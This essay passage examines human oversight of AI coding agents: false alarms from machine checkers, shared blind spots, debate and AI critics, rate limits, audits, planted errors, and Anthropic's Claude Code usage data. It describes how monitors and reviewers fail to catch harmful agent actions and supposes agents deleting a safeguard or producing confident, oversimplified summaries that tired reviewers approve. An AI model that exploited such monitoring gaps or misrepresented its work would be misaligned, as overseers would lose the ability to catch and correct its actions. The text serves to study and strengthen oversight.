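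A reader can see at a glance whether a path drawn through a maze runs into a wall. This is similar to the dispatcher's check on a van's round, which needed only some addition. The reader can't check a formula for apartment prices this way, because they still have to know what an apartment is worth.

Explanations from language models raise a further difficulty because the models write persuasively whether or not they are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

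Signal detection theory helps separate these effects. In the last section's example, a reviewer who saw a decision without its rule caught 50 percent of faults and queried 16 percent of sound decisions. A persuasive explanation that contains no useful information might raise her threshold for objecting from 1.0 to 1.5. She would then catch only 31 percent of faults and query 7 percent of sound decisions. A source she can check raises her sensitivity, as seeing the rule did. An organisation that measured only how often people agreed with the system would prefer the persuasive explanation.

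The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Comparison | Average effect of combining people and AI |
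|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually performed better with AI than alone, but when the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person usually made the results worse. This is what one would expect if people overruled too many of the AI's correct decisions or let through the errors they were there to catch. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to the results.

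The average is consistent with the maze studies. Many of the experiments compared different tasks and kinds of explanation, and if some explanations make checking easier while others only persuade or distract, their effects can largely cancel out. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often found no benefit because the explanations did not make verification much easier. The meta-analysis also measured overall performance, whereas a monitor may accept a few needless queries to catch one disastrous fault.

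Most participants in experiments like these are also new to the task, with a few minutes' practice and little at stake. A developer who knows her own shop can recognise a bad explanation of its payment code more easily than a volunteer can recognise a bad apartment price. But she sees far more explanations in a day than the participants did, and nearly all of them accompany changes that are fine.

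If an agent writes that it removed a redundant check, the monitor can quickly read and easily accept that reason, but she still has to find out whether the check was redundant. With a test order that shows the customer paying twice, she can verify the problem in seconds without knowing anything about the network that wrote the code.

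## Ways to bring checking within human reach

The developer cannot review 1,200 actions an hour, and explanations save her time only when they make a fault easy to verify. She can let a machine do most of the checking and review only the actions it flags as suspicious. The company can also change the work so that fewer actions need her attention, or so that they can wait until she gets to them. Some harmful actions will get through with either approach, so the important measures are how many get through and how much effort it takes to catch the rest.

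### Machine checkers and false alarms

A machine checker examines every action and flags the ones that look harmful. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the checker flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. (Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, so the first figure is plausible.) People then receive

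$$0.90 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900 \approx 10{,}090\ \text{flags a day}$$

At two minutes each, the flags take 336 hours to review, a day's work for 42 people. Reviewing every action would take nearly 4,200 people, so the checker saves a great deal of work. But almost all of the flags are false alarms. A checker with a tenth as many would change the reviewers' job considerably:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
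|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 10,089 | 1,090 |
| Full-time reviewers, at 2 minutes a flag | 42 | 4.5 |
| Flags that concern a harmful action | 1 in 112 | 1 in 12 |
| Harmful actions the checker misses | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions people catch, if they recognise 80% | 72 | 72 |
| Harmful actions people catch, if they adjust to how rare harm is | 8 | 38 |

Ten harmful actions a day get past the checker in both cases. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help catch these, because no reviewer sees them.

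In the coverage formula, the checker lowers $n$, the number of actions people must review, and adds a factor $q$, the share of faults it flags. People then catch a share $q \times k \times d$ of the faults. When there are enough reviewers to cover every flag, this is $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.8$, or 72 percent.

The 80 percent figure is optimistic, because people who look for rare faults become reluctant to report them. The 8 and the 38 in the table come from the threshold formula given earlier, for reviewers with a sensitivity of 2 who try to minimize their total mistakes. Reducing false alarms therefore saves wages and makes reviewers more likely to act on the flags that matter. Bainbridge similarly worried that too many flashing red lights in control rooms would confuse operators.

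Raising the checker's threshold for flagging an action can cut false alarms to 0.1 percent, but the checker will then miss more harmful actions. If its scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, detection falls from 90 to about 70 percent, and about 30 of every 100 harmful actions get through instead of 10. To cut false alarms without losing detection, engineers need a checker that is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

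### Who notices when the checker fails

Bainbridge thought people could not watch for unlikely faults, so an alarm system had to do it. But someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. She did not expect operators to notice if the alarm system had worked acceptably for a long time, and suggested giving them "alarms on alarms" if necessary.

If the company's checker stopped recognising harmful actions altogether but kept raising its false alarms, the number of flags would fall by 90 a day, from 10,089 to 9,999. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 100, so nobody watching the total would notice the failure.

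The company could have people audit a random sample of the actions the checker did not flag. Auditing 1,000 a day would take about four full-time reviewers. While the checker was working normally, they would find one missed harmful action roughly every three months, which is much too infrequent to measure how well the checker works.

A better test is for engineers to prepare harmful actions in a safe copy of the system and feed them to the checker. A working checker should flag about 45 out of 50 such actions a day. If it flags only 30, the engineers know the same day that something is wrong. This test takes very little reviewer time, but it covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

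Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and engineers can follow this advice by making agents stop whenever the checker crashes or cannot read an action. The agents lose some working time, but people notice failures that would otherwise be silent.

A second checker can catch what the first one misses. If each flags 90 percent of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only one harmful action in 100 gets past both. But the reviewers receive both sets of false alarms, about 20,000 flags a day, so the company needs 83 reviewers instead of 42 to see nine more harmful actions.

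If the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, the company may gain nothing from it. Two checkers built on the same language model are likely to overlook many of the same things. A checker built on the same model as the agent may also miss the agent's mistakes. If the agent treats the deletion of the payment safeguard as routine cleanup, the checker may too.

Shared blind spots also limit systems that use the model's confidence to decide which cases people check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this approach on fact-checking. The model was more accurate than human raters when it was confident and less accurate when it was not, so a combined system could do better by sending low-confidence cases to people. This worked because the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but people in such a system never see the cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

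### AI critics and debate

A flag shows the developer where to look, but she still has to work out what is wrong. An AI critic writes out the objection, ideally in a form she can test, such as a sample order that charges the customer twice. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI model judges between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

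Early results from debate were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped most when the judge could not see the text containing the answer, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting it. A developer can already see the code, so Elasky and colleagues tested a situation closer to hers, although their judges were AI models.

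A stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution. Another instance of that model, the critic, read the solution and argued that it was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge saw only the defence, a setup called consultancy. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark.

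The researchers did not score judges by simple accuracy, because a judge who approved everything would do well whenever most solutions were right. For wrong solutions, let $P$ be the share of the judge's rejections that were justified and $Q$ the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. The $F_1$ score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

The measure averages two scores, calculated the same way for correct and incorrect solutions. If 30 of 100 solutions are wrong, a judge who approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate but scores only 41 percent on this measure.

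Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. For payment code, rejecting more wrong solutions is more valuable than accepting more correct ones.

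The critic seemed to help only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge then checked its claims. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at this task. The judges also checked much less once a critic took part, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them.

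A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This keeps $c$ low because the developer only has to test one objection rather than read a whole debate.

Human judges have also benefited from debate, though modestly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who were not experts on the subjects debated. Before and after reading a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose between two statements, for example that a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or that it was on a test flight. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

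Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who questioned a single AI arguing for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished 9 points ahead despite improving by 16. Its final accuracy was not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and too low for a reviewer to safely approve payment code.

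The results improved when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the question afterwards added nothing, so an organisation could save time by having them vote separately, but it would still need several reviewers for each decision. A six-turn debate, with up to 100 words per turn, also takes one and a half to two minutes to read at the speeds given earlier, so debate can raise $d$ but uses up a lot of $R$.

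AI judges did not benefit consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Adding copies of one model to a panel of AI judges may help little. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-judge panels drawn from different models, but did not help the panels of copies. Carro and colleagues had given about half of these judges false beliefs, so the scores do not show how accurate the models normally are. The difference between mixed panels and panels of copies supports building a second checker on a different model from the first.

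In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AI advisers cooperate instead of competing, narrowing their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. The paper reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average, and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions. The approach fits with the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when they made checking easy.

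However, help from an AI often doesn't improve people's judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers on subjects they knew little about. No form of assistance gave them an overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The paper notes that people find it hard to improve on a model that is already very accurate, and people monitoring a good system are usually in that position.

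### Slowing the system down

The company can also change the task. Each of the following measures changes a different part of the coverage calculation or the deadline:

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | Shortens $t_{\text{intervene}}$ and removes the wait for a person | Lost work when a healthy system stops |
| Rate limit | Lowers $n$ | Speed |
| Temporary halt | Lengthens $t_{\text{harm}}$ | Delay for harmless actions too |
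| Approval only for irreversible actions | Lowers $n$ | Harm from other actions before anyone undoes them |
| Batch review | Lowers $c$ for each action | Later detection |
| Random audits | Use a small, fixed part of $R$ to measure the fault rate | Most faults go uncaught |
| Planted errors | Measure $d$, and may raise it | Extra reviews |

The stop button in Article 14 is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. With automatic shutdown, engineers decide that in advance. Knight Capital's account had a $2 million limit, and a computer could have disconnected the trading system as soon as the account passed it, without anyone first having to work out where the positions came from. The limit is hard to choose, because one that is too tight keeps stopping the system for no good reason and one that is too loose allows large losses before the shutdown. A shutdown rule also protects only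 against problems that affect what it measures.

Rate limits are simple, but they slow the agents down. If the ten agents took 96 actions an hour between them instead of 1,200, the developer would be at 80 percent load and could finish a review within 2.5 minutes on average, but the company would lose 92 percent of the agents' speed. That is acceptable for a few sensitive operations, such as issuing refunds, but most companies would not accept it for everything.

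A halt lets a system run at full speed until something looks wrong. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, except late in the day. That is far too little time to review the trades, but people can check for an obvious malfunction.

### Asking for fewer approvals

A late check can still be useful if the action is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a software tool by an agent. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the developer's ten agents, they would take about ten irreversible actions an hour.

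She could then spend five minutes on each one and still keep up. But she would be busy 80 percent of the time, and the waiting-time formula gives an average delay of 25 minutes before an agent could proceed. If she took two minutes, the delay would be about three minutes. Even with so few approvals, checking more carefully slows the agents down.

She also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. If an agent deletes the safeguard against double charging, she can restore the line in seconds, and the harm starts only when the new version reaches customers. So it makes sense to let agents edit freely but require approval for the release, when she needs to look for everything that might matter.

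Mitchell and colleagues suggest batching such work, so that the agent finishes a logical unit and the user reviews all its changes together. Suppose a developer needs ten minutes to review 20 related edits one at a time, because she has to recall the context each time, but only four minutes to review them as a batch. Her review time falls from 30 seconds per action to 12, and coverage rises from 10 to 25 percent. She can also spot faults that appear only across several edits. But if she approves a batch at a glance, she lets through every fault in it.

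### Audits and planted errors

A random audit checks only a sample of actions, so it will not catch every fault in time. If one action in 100 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one fault, and checking it takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds per action. If one action in 10,000 is faulty, the same assurance requires about 30,000 checks, or 250 hours. Random audits are therefore good for finding common problems but likely to miss rare disasters.

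The prospect of an audit may also make reviewers more careful. In a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, people held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey warned in their review that these results were not conclusive.

Planted errors show whether reviewers are finding faults, and they can also change how reviewers behave. In the earlier example, a reviewer who tried to make as few mistakes as possible caught 10 percent of faults when one change in 100 was faulty and 46 percent when one in ten was. The company can raise the share of faulty changes from one in 100 to one in ten by adding ten planted faults to every 100 real changes. The reviewer then has 10 percent more work, but she catches 46 percent of faults instead of 10 percent if she responds as the formula predicts.

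Planted errors may also make the reviewer distrust the agent. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate deliberately to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. The company can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors, and by revealing each one after the review so that it does not count against the agent. Telling reviewers creates another risk, which Zerilli and colleagues describe in a footnote to *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the paper that named the capacity problem. Staff who know about planted cases might assume that an odd-looking case is probably not real.

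### Dividing the work

Since training does little to prevent complacency, Zerilli and colleagues see only three options in high-stakes work:

- use a less reliable system, which people will not trust too much;
- split the task into parts and automate only some of them;
- wait until the system is better than people before deploying it.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend combining the second and third options, so that machines do the parts they do better than people, without supervision, and people do the rest. Splitting the task is not enough by itself, because someone who still has to monitor a mostly reliable automated part may become complacent about that part too. However, they think large, sophisticated systems probably pose a greater problem than small ones.

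They advise caution about using a less reliable system and suggest it mainly for tools that use information people lack, such as a program that finds patterns in millions of criminal records. They regard planted errors as a disguised version of this option, because the errors make a good system look worse than it is. However, using a poor system makes the capacity problem worse.

Zerilli and colleagues classify a mostly reliable system with a human monitor as dangerous, and today's coding agents seem to fit that description. Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that a second monitor would help, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task. The AI judges that stopped verifying once a critic took part behaved similarly.

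Their model of a well-divided task is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment and lost earnings after injuries. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent. When they wrote, it was about to introduce a program that had learned from 12 million earlier claims. The program would process each claim in four steps:

1. It checks that the claim is complete.
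2. It looks for words that match a known type of accident, such as a fall.
3. It estimates the probability that staff would accept the claim, and accepts it if the score is high enough.
4. Otherwise it estimates how complex the claim is, accepts it if it is simple, and sends it to staff if it is not.

The program can accept a claim but never decline one. If it fails at any step, a person takes over. A claimant with a cut that needs stitches gets a quick answer, while staff handle claims involving several severe injuries. This lowers $n$ in the coverage formula for the staff, so they have more time for each difficult claim.

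This design works because accepting a claim is both common and fairly harmless, even when it is a mistake. If the program wrongly accepts a claim, the corporation loses some money, but no injured person goes without treatment. The developer cannot copy the design directly, because her common answer, approval, is also the one that lets faults through. She can apply it to part of her work by letting a program approve changes to product descriptions while she reviews every change to payment code herself.

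### Supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that good oversight requires, and list measures to counteract this in six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | Agents need approval only for actions that call for human judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | The system tracks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant |
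| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks or rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit personally from approving the work |

The evidence for these measures varies. Mackworth's experiments support breaks, though his participants were watching a clock, not an AI system. The maze experiments support rewards for correct answers. Zerilli and colleagues consider planted errors promising but wanted more research before recommending specific rules. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into AI advice to support requiring users to commit to a decision first, but they acknowledge early signs that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

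They present two measures as new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other looks for signs that an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. They call for more empirical research and do not report a trial of the whole set.

Most of these measures are meant to keep $d$ from falling, and some increase $c$. If recording her own decision first raises the developer's review time from 30 seconds to five minutes, her coverage of the ten agents falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Such a slow review is practical only after the company has cut the number of decisions that reach her.

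Behavioural monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and people may start adjusting their behaviour to suit the measure, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave a change open on her screen while she reads her email. Similarly, Bainbridge noticed that operators who had to keep a log so that they would pay attention could write the numbers down without taking them in.

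Poor reviewing can also affect the next version of an agent. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop. Companies therefore have a reason to audit approvals before training on them.

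Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's usage study provides some evidence on how people do adapt. It covers the period from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

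Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it suggests that people who switch off approvals still pay some attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favourably, noting that experienced users give agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91 percent of turns still ran without interruption.

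The study does not show how good the oversight was, because nobody can calculate the share of mistakes users caught without knowing how many the agents made. Suppose a new user's agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of turns, and an experienced user's agent, working on harder tasks, makes one in 20 percent. If every interruption caught a mistake, the new user would catch half of them by interrupting 5 percent of turns, and the experienced user would catch 45 percent by interrupting 9 percent. The experienced user would be a slightly worse monitor despite interrupting nearly twice as often.

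Many interruptions were unrelated to faults. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. In another 14 percent, they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate therefore overstates how often people caught a fault. It also leaves out faults they noticed afterwards and repaired.

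The two groups of users may differ in other ways. Someone who reaches 750 sessions has chosen to keep using the product and probably knew more about programming from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, so lawyers or doctors might not change their habits in the same way.

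On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people seemed to supervise complex work less. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and in 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Some companies may also have people review the work later, which Anthropic cannot see.

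Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can help a monitor with limited time by directing her to cases the agent finds unclear. But an agent that mistakes the safeguard for redundant code has no reason to ask about it.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the coverage formula supports at least the case against requiring approval of every action. To test whether experienced users can monitor and intervene effectively, researchers would need to know which turns contained faults. They could plant faults in realistic sessions and record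 how many users stopped the agent in time.
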